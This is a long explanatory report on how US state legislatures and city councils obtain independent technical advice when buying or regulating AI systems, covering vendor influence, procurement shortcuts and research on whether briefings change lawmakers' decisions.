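# Independent technical advice on AI for state legislatures and city councils

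## Why is the seller often the only technical expert a council or legislature hears?

When a city council or state legislature in the United States considers an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the person in the room who understands it best usually works for the vendor, because public agencies get most of these systems from companies that sell or license them. The systems include chatbots that answer residents' questions, license plate readers that record passing vehicles' plates and let police search them, and gunshot detection systems that use microphones and software to classify sounds as gunfire and alert police. Lawmakers decide which AI systems agencies may buy, how agencies may use them, and what rules the vendors must follow. They often need independent technical advice, meaning an explanation from someone who has examined the system and whom the seller neither pays nor picks.

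Lawmakers can get technical advice from other sources. Some states have technology offices, some legislatures employ analysts, and public auditors review systems after they are bought. Science fellows, university clinics, citizen privacy boards and coalitions of governments also give advice, and some people have proposed reviving the technology office that Congress closed in the 1990s. But these sources compete for lawmakers' attention with a seller who is already part of the discussion.

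The seller's position depends on what the vote is about. A city council may vote on a contract or on a use policy, a written rule on what an agency may do with a technology and who may see its data. The vendor is then a party to the deal. Some cities have surveillance ordinances that require the council to hold these votes. When a state legislature considers a statute, the AI company testifying may be one the statute would bind. Both bodies also approve spending. A grant program can determine which product agencies buy without the members ever seeing a contract, and a vendor benefits if the grant's conditions happen to describe its own product.

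### How a city buys an AI system

Cities buy AI from outside suppliers under the same procurement rules they use for pencils and school buses. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) traces the process through interviews with 19 employees of seven cities.

A purchase begins when a department decides that it needs something. In a full procurement, the city then publishes a request for proposals (RFP), which describes the need and invites vendors to answer in detail. Staff score the answers after the deadline. In one past IT purchase that a procurement specialist showed the researchers, ten city employees each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. After choosing a winner, the city negotiates a contract, which fixes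 the price and the term and may settle who pays if, for instance, a resident sues over bias. Much of the text comes from templates that lawyers on either side wrote in advance, and the details can cause problems later. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract included only five support calls.

In some of the seven cities, staff must bring every contract to the city council as legislation. In others, a purchase can go through without council legislation.

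When a council does vote, it therefore votes near the end of the purchasing process, when the losing bidders, who had a motive to point out the winner's faults, are no longer involved. The staff who scored the proposals now want approval for their choice, and so does the vendor. Possibly nobody on the city's side has used the product, since the cities in the study had to sign a contract before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. Once harms came to light, three of the interviewees regretted the terms they had negotiated. A city's IT department ordinarily reviews security, ease of use and fit with existing software, and its reviewers tend to assume that a program does what its maker built it to do. That is a fair assumption for a payroll system, but it is the main thing to check in software that makes predictions.

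### Purchases that skip steps

Cities also set cost thresholds below which an employee can buy something without inviting bids, often with a city purchasing card. Olivia, a procurement director in the study, described this as triage, with the city treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest.

That logic works badly for AI. One city in the study ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In slides on their findings, Johnson and colleagues list the PredPol predictive policing tool, which raised concerns about racial bias in Los Angeles, at $50,000, and the facial recognition system behind wrongful arrests in Detroit at $1,045,843. A city with a threshold between those two prices would have scrutinized only the facial recognition system.

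Free software can escape council review altogether. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how Palantir, a data analytics company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software. Because the city paid nothing, the gift never triggered a council debate, and council members did not know the partnership existed. The public learned of it in 2018. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already has under contract, sometimes without telling the staff. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems that vendors control, describes the same pattern of cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations, and adds that many agencies short of technical staff see buying from a vendor as their only option.

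Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by routes like these. They did not count purchases, so "most" is the impression of 19 well-placed people. Still, the finding is a problem for reformers who focus on improving RFP questions, because a purchase on a city card has no RFP.

A piggyback contract is a purchase under a contract that another government has already negotiated. *The ABCs of Piggybacking*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that serves local governments in Washington State, says the practice reduces paperwork, saves time, and combines the buying power of several agencies. It also warns that a city may pay for terms it doesn't need and might do better by running its own competition. Washington's rules concern the honesty of the original bidding. *Piggybacking under Washington State Law* (2023), from the Washington State Auditor's Office, says the buyer must verify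 that the first agency ran the procurement itself rather than piggybacking on another contract. Neither document mentions a requirement to test the product again.

A city that buys technology through another city's contract can end up relying on whatever technical questions the first city asked or forgot to ask. The City of Flagstaff's *Cooperative Purchase Contract* (2024), from Arizona, covers $124,100 of hardware and software from Flock Safety, the license plate reader company. Tempe ran the competition, all of Tempe's terms apply, and the price follows Tempe's price list. The contract renews whenever Tempe's does unless Flagstaff gives notice. Flagstaff's city manager or purchasing director can approve a price increase of less than $50,000, and anything larger goes to the council.

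Sometimes a council does vote but is offered only one product. Managers at the City of Troy, Michigan, recommended that the council waive bidding and buy Flock cameras through a purchasing cooperative, at about $74,050 for the first year and $66,000 for the second. A vendor may even supply the justification for skipping competitive bidding, as Flock's chief executive did in a June 2024 letter to the police chief of Woodburn, Oregon. *Sole Source Letter for Flock Safety LPR Camera Service* (Langley, 2024) certifies that Flock is the only maker of the Flock camera and the only provider of its associated services, and lists features including a total weight under five pounds. Any company could make similar claims about its own branded product. A council member would need someone other than the vendor to explain whether a rival's heavier camera would do the same job.

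Denver eventually found a rival to Flock, but only after the mayor's office had twice extended the city's use of Flock cameras without a council vote. Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers* reports that in May 2025 the council unanimously rejected a two-year extension for the city's 111 cameras. Mayor Mike Johnston's office, facing a backlash, had asked members to vote it down. Over the summer the office approved a new contract for just under $500,000, the amount at which the council gets a vote. In October it added five months at no cost, also without a vote.

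The October deal had stricter terms than the earlier one, including $100,000 fines for improper release of data and a ban on searches about immigration or reproductive health care (Axios, *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal*, 2025). But the mayor's staff negotiated those terms alone with the company. Councilmember Flor Alvidrez told reporters she had learned of the extension from the news (Denver7, *'Not a pattern I want to see continue'*). The mayor's policy director replied that there was wide agreement that the technology works, and the city, by its own count, credits the cameras with 352 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles. When a contract came to a vote in March 2026, the council voted 7 to 6 for a one-year, $150,000 deal with Flock's competitor Axon. Members argued over whether to approve it before the city's surveillance task force and others could write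 the guardrails (Denver Gazette, 2026).

### What city employees told the researchers

For the Carnegie Mellon University and University of Pittsburgh study, Johnson and colleagues spoke with 19 people between December 2023 and June 2024, in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. They started with their own contacts in four cities and asked them for introductions elsewhere. Seven of the eight cities they invited agreed to take part, covering all four census regions. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments, a few ran them, and the rest came from budget, purchasing or personnel offices. The researchers asked each person to describe an example AI purchase and then explain what made such purchases hard. They sorted 23 hours of recordings into themes and checked the answers against purchasing handbooks and AI policies where they could get them.

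Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. The people who had to question the vendors often didn't know where to begin. One procurement specialist told the team, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Sales representatives did much of the teaching, through demonstrations that resembled pitches. Several employees said vendors did not volunteer basic facts about their systems. One team buying a chatbot service never considered that it might give residents wrong answers or discussed inaccuracy with the vendor, even though false answers were among the best-known faults of chatbots at the time.

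City employees who questioned vendors got only some of the information they needed. Some vendors declined to answer, citing intellectual property. Employees said vendors refused to tell them how accurate a product was for different demographic groups or whether the vendor would train its models on city data. Jennifer is a privacy manager in a large city. Her department asked a vendor for an R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but had nobody who could judge whether the answer was good. Vendors also measured performance on their own private datasets, so the city couldn't compare products. A gunshot detection vendor gave the city neither evaluations nor advice on how to do one, and the staff worked out their own measures.

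One drone company was open about where its system performed poorly, and the city changed its use policy to keep the drones out of those places. In a city that requires an AI review before any purchase, Rebecca, an IT director, turned down a product after the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Three of the seven cities had set up such a review, and some borrowed questions from the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions that vendors answer. The reviewers' authority seems to have mattered as much as their expertise. In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

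The researchers acknowledge that recruiting through contacts skewed the sample toward large cities. Employees of smaller places felt the furthest behind, so the typical American town is probably worse off than the seven cities studied. Keeping the cities anonymous made people willing to talk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the anecdotes against the contracts. The interviews took place when cities were only starting to write AI rules.

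The most important limit for lawmakers is that the researchers spoke to staff but not to council members, vendors or residents. The chatbot example shows that the buying team didn't discuss wrong answers, but the study doesn't show whether a council member asked about them later. Still, it would be surprising if a council regularly heard about risks that neither its own staff nor the vendor had thought of, unless a resident raised them.

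### Part-time legislatures and ready-made bills

State legislatures have the same problem and less time to deal with it. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 48 states by mid-2026. That is an average of 28 per state in half a year, on top of legislators' other work.

Many of the people reading those bills have other jobs. In 2012 Gene Whisnant, a state representative in Oregon, said his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was out of session. Two environmental groups counted 41 states with part-time legislators in 2002, and 33 of those states had no paid legislative staff. The figures are old, and the groups were making a case against business lobbying. In Virginia, one legislator complained in 1981 of having more than 1,600 documents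 to read in five weeks, and another, Patrick Hope, said in 2013, "we don't have the staff, we don't know what we don't know".

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) examined whether thin legislative staffing changes what becomes law. He studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group founded in 1973 that brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills, which legislators can introduce in their own states. At the time, companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong. Legislators paid $50 and received bill text, research on request, and expert witnesses. Hertel-Fernandez argues that this help works as a subsidy. Writing a law takes ideas, research and testimony, and legislators who lack them will pass more bills that come with that work already done.

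To test it, he used a leaked ALEC scorecard from 1995, which listed 231 enactments of its bills across 49 states (Kentucky's legislature was not in session). He combined it with a survey in which legislators reported how they spent their time and whom they counted as supporters. The median state had enacted three ALEC bills. His model predicts about 14 enactments for the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy and about two for the state whose legislators spent the largest. He then studied 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership post, and so less access to committee staff, drew on ALEC for about 17 percent of the bills they sponsored, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more posts.

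Ideology matters too, and it compounds the effect of staffing. Among the most conservative legislators, the copying rate was 35 percent with no staff posts and 10 percent with three. Among the most liberal, staffing made no detectable difference. So legislators copy from people they already tend to agree with, and do so more when they have no one else to ask.

Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he had only one year of data, that the scorecard came from ALEC itself (he checked the entries in ten states and matched nearly all of them to real laws), and that a correlation can't prove the same legislators would have behaved differently with more staff. He also had no comparable labor group to study alongside ALEC. He reports a competing view from the political scientist Lynda Powell, who has argued that interest groups have more sway in full-time, well-staffed legislatures, because a seat there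 is worth more and campaigns cost more. Both claims could be true, since hers concerns campaign money and his concerns information. Together they suggest that hiring staff reduces lobbyists' influence through information but not through campaign money.

None of those 1995 bills was about AI. The best-documented AI case is Workday, which sells human resources software, including tools that help employers screen job applicants. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared AI bills from early 2024 with a draft bill that Workday had marked confidential, and found closely similar language in six states: California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Critics worried about a passage that limits the rules to tools that a company builds or markets to be the "controlling factor" in a decision such as hiring. An employer who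 says a person makes the final call would fall outside the law, and the bills did not provide for an outside auditor to check. They relied on impact assessments, which the company that makes or uses the tool can do itself.

Lawmakers were fairly open about their contact with Workday. Connecticut senator James Maroney confirmed that he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model legislation, and Washington representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies to avoid conflicting state laws. Workday denied lobbying on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, so it is unclear how the wording got there; legislators also copy each other. The company defended the "controlling factor" language as a real distinction between software that decides and software that informs a person who decides. The Record reported that a Workday lobbyist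 told a Washington hearing that few candidates for office give AI as much thought as Workday does. That is true, and it is why lawmakers can end up relying on the seller for technical advice.

Workday helped develop California's AB 2930 but did not control later drafts. After the bill was amended, the company moved from endorsing it to "support if amended", Pluribus News reported.

Unions and advocacy groups, as well as vendors, write for or lobby legislators. CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), published by the Communications Workers of America, a union, provides criteria and sample bills focused on surveillance and automated management. Between January and mid-March, two advocacy groups, Encode AI and SAIP, spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska, where they backed a bill to make chatbot companies submit safety plans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state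 AI regulation push has links to the Left*. A legislator who hears from a company and a union gets two sides of a policy argument, but neither side will necessarily have tested the software.

Outsiders learn of these exchanges mostly by luck, through a leaked draft or a press release that thanks a company. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for records of industry contacts about SB 53, a California AI bill that changed late in the process, legislative officials declined to release them. The state's open records law exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so the known cases are a minimum.

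### The Kansas demonstration

In February 2024 the Kansas House committee on the school budget invited Kieran Carroll, an executive of ZeroEyes, to speak. ZeroEyes makes software that scans security camera feeds for visible guns and sends an alert once the company's staff have checked the image. *Kansas bill dangles cash to persuade K-12 school districts* (Carpenter, 2024) describes the session as an "informational" hearing, a format in which competitors and opponents don't get to testify. The chair, Kristey Williams, urged Carroll to give a live demonstration. The company had four lobbyists in the state.

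An early version of the bill that followed named ZeroEyes as the product that would qualify schools for part of a $5 million state grant program. The final version dropped the name but required the software to have a patent and a federal anti-terrorism designation, be in use in at least 30 states, and recognize at least 300 subclasses of firearm. Lieb and Hanna (2024), in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states*, found that only ZeroEyes met all the conditions. They list Michigan and Utah among the states where laws already favored the company in the same way. A ZeroEyes co-founder told them, "We're not paying legislators to write us into their bills." Williams argued that student safety could not wait for ordinary bidding.

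The House passed the bill 115 to 2 and the Senate 35 to 2, but it also contained the annual budget for public schools, so the margins are weak evidence of what members thought of gun detection. Governor Laura Kelly then vetoed the conditions and kept the $5 million. The Insurance Journal (2024) reported that she objected because the conditions would have turned the program "into a no-bid contract". Her objection was about competition, not whether the software worked well enough to deserve the money. An executive at Omnilert, a rival company, had contacted her office to ask for the veto, so a seller was also among those opposing the conditions.

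ZeroEyes estimated that covering all 1,300 school buildings with 25 cameras each would cost $8.5 million a year. That is more than the entire grant program, from which districts had requested $14 million the year before. Jason Stoddard, who chairs a national council of school safety directors, told Lieb and Hanna that the technology was wonderful but probably not the priority for 95 percent of schools, which also need door locks and radios. A company that doesn't sell locks or radios has no reason to point out that schools may need them more.

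### Four tests of independence

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, talking to Transformer about Congress, described the missing figure as a broker who helps legislators understand "what they're not being told". To tell a broker from another interested party takes something more exact. Technical advice counts as independent if it passes four tests:

1. The seller does not pay for it.
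2. Neither the seller nor the buying agency chooses the adviser.
3. The adviser can examine the system or its data.
4. The adviser can publish the findings.

The rule on payment needs little defense. The rule on who chooses the adviser covers the buying agency because, by the time a contract reaches a council, the agency wants it approved as much as the vendor does. The adviser needs access because some vendors call their accuracy figures proprietary, and an adviser who can't examine those figures can only repeat the vendor's marketing. Publication lets members, reporters and losing bidders check the work, and it stops an agency from shelving a report it dislikes.

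The Kansas demonstration fails the test of payment because ZeroEyes sent its own executive. It comes closer on choice, since the committee chair issued the invitation and she was neither the seller nor a school district. But it still fails, because she invited a company, and a company picks its own speaker. It passes on access, but only because ZeroEyes made the software. It also passes on publication, at least in form, since the session was on the legislature's YouTube channel.

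A vendor may have no reason to publish everything it is free to publish, which is why an adviser must pass all four tests. The committee heard that the company's alerts had led directly to about a dozen arrests in the previous year. To weigh that number, a member would want to know how many alerts the company sent, how many were false, and how many guns the cameras missed. In a sales handout on file with the Iowa legislature, ZeroEyes states that biases "aren't an issue" because the software looks only for a firearm. An outside tester would want to check whether it mistakes a phone or a power drill for a pistol more often in poor light, or when certain people are holding the object. The demonstration usefully showed members that the software could pick out a gun on a live feed, but not how often it fails.

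The tests for independence are strict, and they exclude people whose advice is worth having. Rebecca, the IT director who turned a vendor away, does not pass, because she worked for the city that was buying. Neither does a consultant hired by the purchasing department, or a university team that an agency brings in to evaluate its own pilot, unless someone else chooses them. Omnilert took no money from ZeroEyes and had a strong motive to find fault with its product, but it had no access to ZeroEyes' software and was selling gun detection too.

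## Do lawmakers act on independent evidence when they get it?

An adviser can pass all four tests of independence and still make no difference. To judge whether advice mattered, it helps to separate four levels of effect:

1. The advice reached members before the vote.
2. It changed the terms, such as the price, the use policy or what the vendor must disclose.
3. It changed the vote.
4. It led to better results once the agency was using the system.

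Paper records are often enough to establish whether advice reached members or changed a contract's terms. A council's agenda packet is dated, and anyone can compare the draft contract with the signed one. It is much harder to show whether the advice affected the vote or later results.

Suppose a city council has five weeks to decide whether to buy software that scores applications for rent assistance and flags likely fraud. The housing department wants it, and the vendor reports that it is 94 percent accurate. The council hires a statistician, who explains that if 20 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, software that is right 94 percent of the time will flag about 19 of the frauds and about 59 honest families. The council adds a clause requiring an employee to review every flag within five days, then approves the contract by 6 votes to 3.

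The clause clearly came from her advice, but nobody can say whether she changed any votes, because nobody can observe how the same nine people would have voted without hearing her. A member who voted no may have been persuaded by her arithmetic, or may have been fighting the mayor over the budget. Members also cite reports that support positions they already held. Party may also affect how they vote. Early AI lawmaking in the United States looked bipartisan, and in *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff studies whether that will last, partly by surveying 129 state legislators in 44 states.

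Researchers usually make up for a missing comparison by studying many cases, but there are few councils to study. Suppose independent advice raised the share of councils that reject a contract from 30 to 40 percent, a large effect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 700 councils, all voting on similar contracts, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To show that the advice also led to better results once the systems were in use, someone would then have to count delayed payments in the cities that received advice and those that didn't.

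### Randomized briefings in a statehouse

Few legislatures are available for a trial, so Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, ran one inside a single legislature. He doesn't name the state, but its legislators work part-time with little staff, like those in many other states. The trial covered 76 members of the 99-seat lower house and 16 bills about military veterans. Zelizer picked four of the bills at random for each member, and a staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members, briefed the member on those four in person. This produced 1,216 pairs of a member and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without.

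The briefings were short and technical. A typical handout covered a bill on scholarships for students in military officer training, whose required courses were using up the credit hours the scholarship allowed. It described current law, the problem, the proposed fix and its cost of more than $200,000 a year. The staffer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. All 76 members agreed to a meeting.

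Zelizer then counted how often members cosponsored a bill, which means signing on publicly as a supporter. They cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills they weren't briefed on and 13.5 percent of the bills they were, an increase of more than 60 percent. The briefings seem to have done more than alert members to bills they would otherwise have missed, because the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which everyone had heard of, as for bills that died earlier.

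Most of the movement came from members who already tended to support the same bills as the sponsor. Members with little in common with the sponsor hardly responded. Zelizer concludes that information made it easier for members to act on their existing leanings, and so drove the two sides further apart. This fits the pattern in the previous section, where legislators short of staff copied model bills mostly from groups they already agreed with.

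One of the 16 bills had a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it, so the briefing criticized the bill. It was also the only bill to draw any no votes on the floor. Among members who had not heard the briefing, 51 of 55 (93 percent) voted for it, compared with 16 of 21 (76 percent) among those who had. These numbers are small, and three more yes votes from the briefed group would have closed most of the 17-point gap. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the fact, and he warns that it may not resemble others.

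The sponsor had apparently corrected the error before the floor debate, so some members seem to have hesitated over a flaw that was no longer there. This complicates Zelizer's view that their hesitation over a flawed bill is reassuring. An adviser on AI would face the problem of outdated findings more often, since a vendor can change its software with any update.

Better evidence on votes comes from a randomized trial. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. This suggests that lawmakers can change their votes in response to new information, but the trial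 tested only information about their constituents' opinions.

Briefings may also influence legislators who don't attend them. In *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) argues that members' positions are linked, so persuading one can lead colleagues to follow. That helps an adviser with time for only a few meetings. It also makes a trial harder to interpret, because some members of the comparison group have heard the briefing secondhand. Zelizer's own results held up when he allowed for this.

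### Does it matter who does the briefing?

A year later Zelizer and two colleagues returned to the same legislature with another set of 16 veterans bills (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). They gave the same information to the caucus staffer and to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who was well known in the building, to pass on to members. Members cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had briefed them on, 13.5 percent of the advocate's, and 16.3 percent of the rest.

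By chance, though, the staffer was assigned more than his share of two popular bills. After adjustment for that, his briefings raised support by an estimated 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The advocate's estimated effect was slightly negative and also indistinguishable from zero.

The researchers ran three more experiments in a full-time Northern legislature. Lobbyists for colleges emailed members asking them to post support for higher education funding on Twitter, and also sent research sheets or economic forecasts to a randomly chosen group of them. Almost nobody posted, and the added research made no difference.

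Camp and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists, though the results are suggestive rather than conclusive. They also suggest that lobbyists may do better earlier, while someone is still drafting the bill or setting the agenda. The lobbyists in their study got involved after that stage. ZeroEyes gave its demonstration in Kansas before there was a bill, and Workday sent legislators a draft.

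### Brazilian mayors and American city departments

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities at its 2016 convention. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described earlier randomized trials in which such letters had increased payments, and handed out a printed summary.

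The session drew 37.9 percent of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked officials in both groups of municipalities whether they were sending reminder letters. About 32 percent of the comparison group were. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. The increase averaged roughly 4 points across all invited municipalities, including those whose mayors did not attend.

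In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programs. To get the results, officials gave up an average of about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They valued larger studies more. Most changed their estimates after seeing the results, but about a quarter did not.

The experiment by Hjort and colleagues with Brazilian mayors is the best evidence that research findings can change what a government does. But the policy, sending tax reminder letters, was cheap and simple, the host was an organization the mayors trusted, and Brazilian mayors can order such letters on their own authority. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation, with no research behind it, might have worked as well.

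American cities have made less use of evidence they produced themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 67 departments in 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019. Most tested small changes to letters and emails. The departments went on to use 27 percent of what they had tested. Success in the trial made little difference, as they kept 30 percent of the ideas that clearly worked and 25 percent of those that had no effect or backfired. They kept 67 percent of the changes to letters they were already sending, compared with 12 percent of new letters.

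DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. They calculate that cities got about a third of the benefit they would have had from adopting every change that worked. That calculation comes closest to measuring better results in practice, but department staff made these decisions without a council vote.

### Researchers in Congress

Members in Zelizer's study got one meeting each. Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested a longer relationship in a study of 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Program staff interviewed aides in some of the offices about their work on child and family policy, assembled teams of researchers with the right expertise, and set up meetings. The other offices got only publicly available research materials.

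Over the next six months, 23.3 percent more of the offices in the program than in the comparison group introduced a child and family bill containing research language. This doesn't mean that 23 percent more bills relied on research, because the figure is a count of offices. The researchers also included bills that merely called for a study, along with those that cited findings. Offices in the program rated research 7 percent more useful for understanding issues, but no more useful for making specific policy decisions, which is the use a council deciding on a contract would need.

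The same team ran the program and evaluated it, which is a reason for some caution. The team's article in Issues in Science and Technology, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, also reports that bills using certain research terms, such as "longitudinal study", were 65 percent more likely to get out of committee. The use of research may not explain this difference, because sponsors with more staff probably write better-researched bills and are also better at moving them.

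### The trial that was about AI

In late 2021, two political scientists working with an AI think tank emailed the offices of about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all in the country. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each office one of three types of message. Some offices got expert information with a fact sheet. Others got a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The rest got only information about the think tank. The researchers counted how many offices clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar on AI.

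The journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the plain description, a difference too small to mean much between the two. Offices in states that had done little on AI were more likely to respond, but so were offices in better-staffed legislatures, which need outside help least.

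A click shows only that someone opened the advice. Scott, Collier and colleagues, in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, also ran a randomized trial of research outreach to state legislators. They too stopped short of votes, and measured whether members used research in public statements. Still, the result for stories should worry an independent adviser, because a vendor usually has a good story, such as an arrest or a recovered car, and an adviser is more likely to bring a statistic, such as an error rate.

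### Salient, credible and legitimate

Trials can measure whether advice had an effect but are less good at explaining why lawmakers ignore so much of it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, looked at how scientific information reached people making decisions about water, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. Their journal article the next year drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on crisis communication. They concluded that people use advice when they see it as having three qualities at once:

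- Salient advice bears on the decision in front of them and arrives in time.
- Credible advice seems to them scientifically sound. Most people can't check this directly, so they go by who did the work and how.
- Legitimate advice comes from a process they consider fair, one that took account of the people affected.

Advice needs to be scientifically credible, relevant to the people it is meant for, and produced through a process they consider fair. Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a major scientific review, because they had little interest in the questions its scientists had chosen. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, developing countries objected that few of their own scientists were taking part.

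An adviser who makes her advice more salient, credible or legitimate often weakens one of the other two qualities. The statistician in the rent-assistance example could make her work more salient by asking council members what they want to know. They might ask how long payments would be delayed in their own wards, which she had not thought to measure. But the members with the most time for her are likely to be those already against the contract, and the housing director will soon be calling her their expert. She could protect her credibility by keeping away from the members and sending her analysis to outside reviewers, but that might take six weeks and the council votes in five. She could make the process more legitimate by bringing in tenants, landlords and the vendor, but they may want to argue about whether the city should be looking for fraud at all, which the council isn't voting on.

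Cash and colleagues describe how doing things in sequence can ease the conflict. Organizers of the US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought regional groups together to help set the agenda, then left much of the analysis to experts. The statistician could hold one public meeting in the first week, where members on both sides, tenants and the vendor put their questions to her. She could then publish the list and work alone. She would lose one of her five weeks, but the housing director would find it harder to say that the opponents had written her questions.

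All three qualities in the framework depend on how the audience perceives the advice, which is a weakness when a company is selling something. A vendor's demonstration can seem relevant, expert and fair to a committee that never hears how often the product fails. So the framework helps predict whether lawmakers will use advice, but not whether the advice is right.

### How far this applies to buying AI

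Some of the evidence applies directly. Lawmakers and mayors make time for neutral briefings when someone offers them, and one staffer briefed 76 legislators in three weeks. A city or state could offer such briefings at little cost.

The rest carries over less well, mainly because nobody in these trials was selling anything. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's legislature represented veterans, and no company stood to lose a contract over the Brazilian mayors' tax reminders. Camp and colleagues found that lobbyists failed to win extra support for a bill, but they didn't test whether a lobbyist can talk members out of an independent adviser's warning, which is the situation a council faces. The department already supports the purchase, so the vendor only has to keep doubts from spreading. The adviser will often give reasons to hesitate, and Zelizer tested advice of that kind on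 only one of 16 bills.

The advisers in the trials could also examine the evidence for what they said. The staffer could read the bill and the state code, and the presenter in Brazil had published studies. An adviser on AI may get nothing except the vendor's own accuracy figure. The statistician's calculation that the software would flag about 59 honest families was useful, but it assumed the 94 percent figure was correct. If the real figure was 85 percent, the software would flag about 147, and she could not find that out unless the vendor let her test it. The trials can't show how useful advice is when the adviser can't check the vendor's figure.

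The size of the request may also matter. Cosponsoring a bill takes a legislator little effort, and a mayor can stop sending letters at any time, but a council that rejects an AI contract overrules its staff after months of work. If the inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in city departments also affects councils, an adviser is more likely to get a clause added to a contract the city is about to sign than to stop the contract or persuade the city to set up a new testing program.

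## Can a state's technology office or AI task force advise the legislature independently?

A state technology office tends to have better access to AI systems than an outside adviser. It runs the networks and software that other agencies use, reviews what they want to buy, and can often inspect systems that legislators know only from descriptions. But the office is part of the executive branch, and its head answers to the governor. The office may also have bought or built the system that lawmakers are asking about.

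### Vermont's Division of Artificial Intelligence

State law makes Vermont's technology office, the Agency of Digital Services, responsible for reviewing and approving all information technology work in state government (Vermont Statutes Online, *Agency of Digital Services*). In its *2026 Annual Report*, the agency describes its job as supporting the administration's goals, and it sets its own targets to match Governor Phil Scott's priorities.

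In 2022 Vermont's legislature created a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the Agency of Digital Services. Under the law (Vermont Statutes Online, *Division of Artificial Intelligence*), the Division reviews the AI systems that state government develops, uses or buys, proposes a code of ethics, and recommends legislation. Every January it must report to three legislative committees on how much agencies use AI, how that affects residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and what to do about systems that nobody has tested for bias. The secretary of Digital Services, whose agency approves the systems, appoints the Division's director.

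The Division started with one position, and the agency lent it parts of other employees' time. Its budget is hard to find. In *Agency of Digital Services SFY27 Budget Request*, Slocum (2026) asked a House committee for $96.6 million for the whole agency and listed AI governance among the services the General Fund would pay for, without giving a separate amount for it. But the money comes from taxpayers through the legislature, so no vendor pays for the Division's advice.

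The law also set up an advisory council, which now has 16 seats. State officials or their designees hold nine, and the governor appoints one more member. The other six seats go to outsiders such as the director of the American Civil Liberties Union of Vermont, or to people chosen by the chief justice, a scientific academy, and associations of doctors, teachers and social workers. Legislative leaders appoint no members, and no seat is reserved for the technology industry.

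According to the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025), members saw the Council as "an advisor to the executive branch". Most of its early work fits that description. It helped produce a code of ethics, guidelines for impact assessments, and rules for state employees who use generative AI.

The clearest record of legislators acting on the Council's advice concerns the Council itself. In its 2025 report, the Council asked for six new members, the power to form subcommittees, and a two-year authorization that would renew automatically unless the legislature ended it. That September, Council chair Xusana Davis and Josiah Raiche, the state's chief data and AI officer, told the legislature's IT oversight committee that an extension to 2030 would also be acceptable (Davis and Raiche, 2025, *AI Council Update*).

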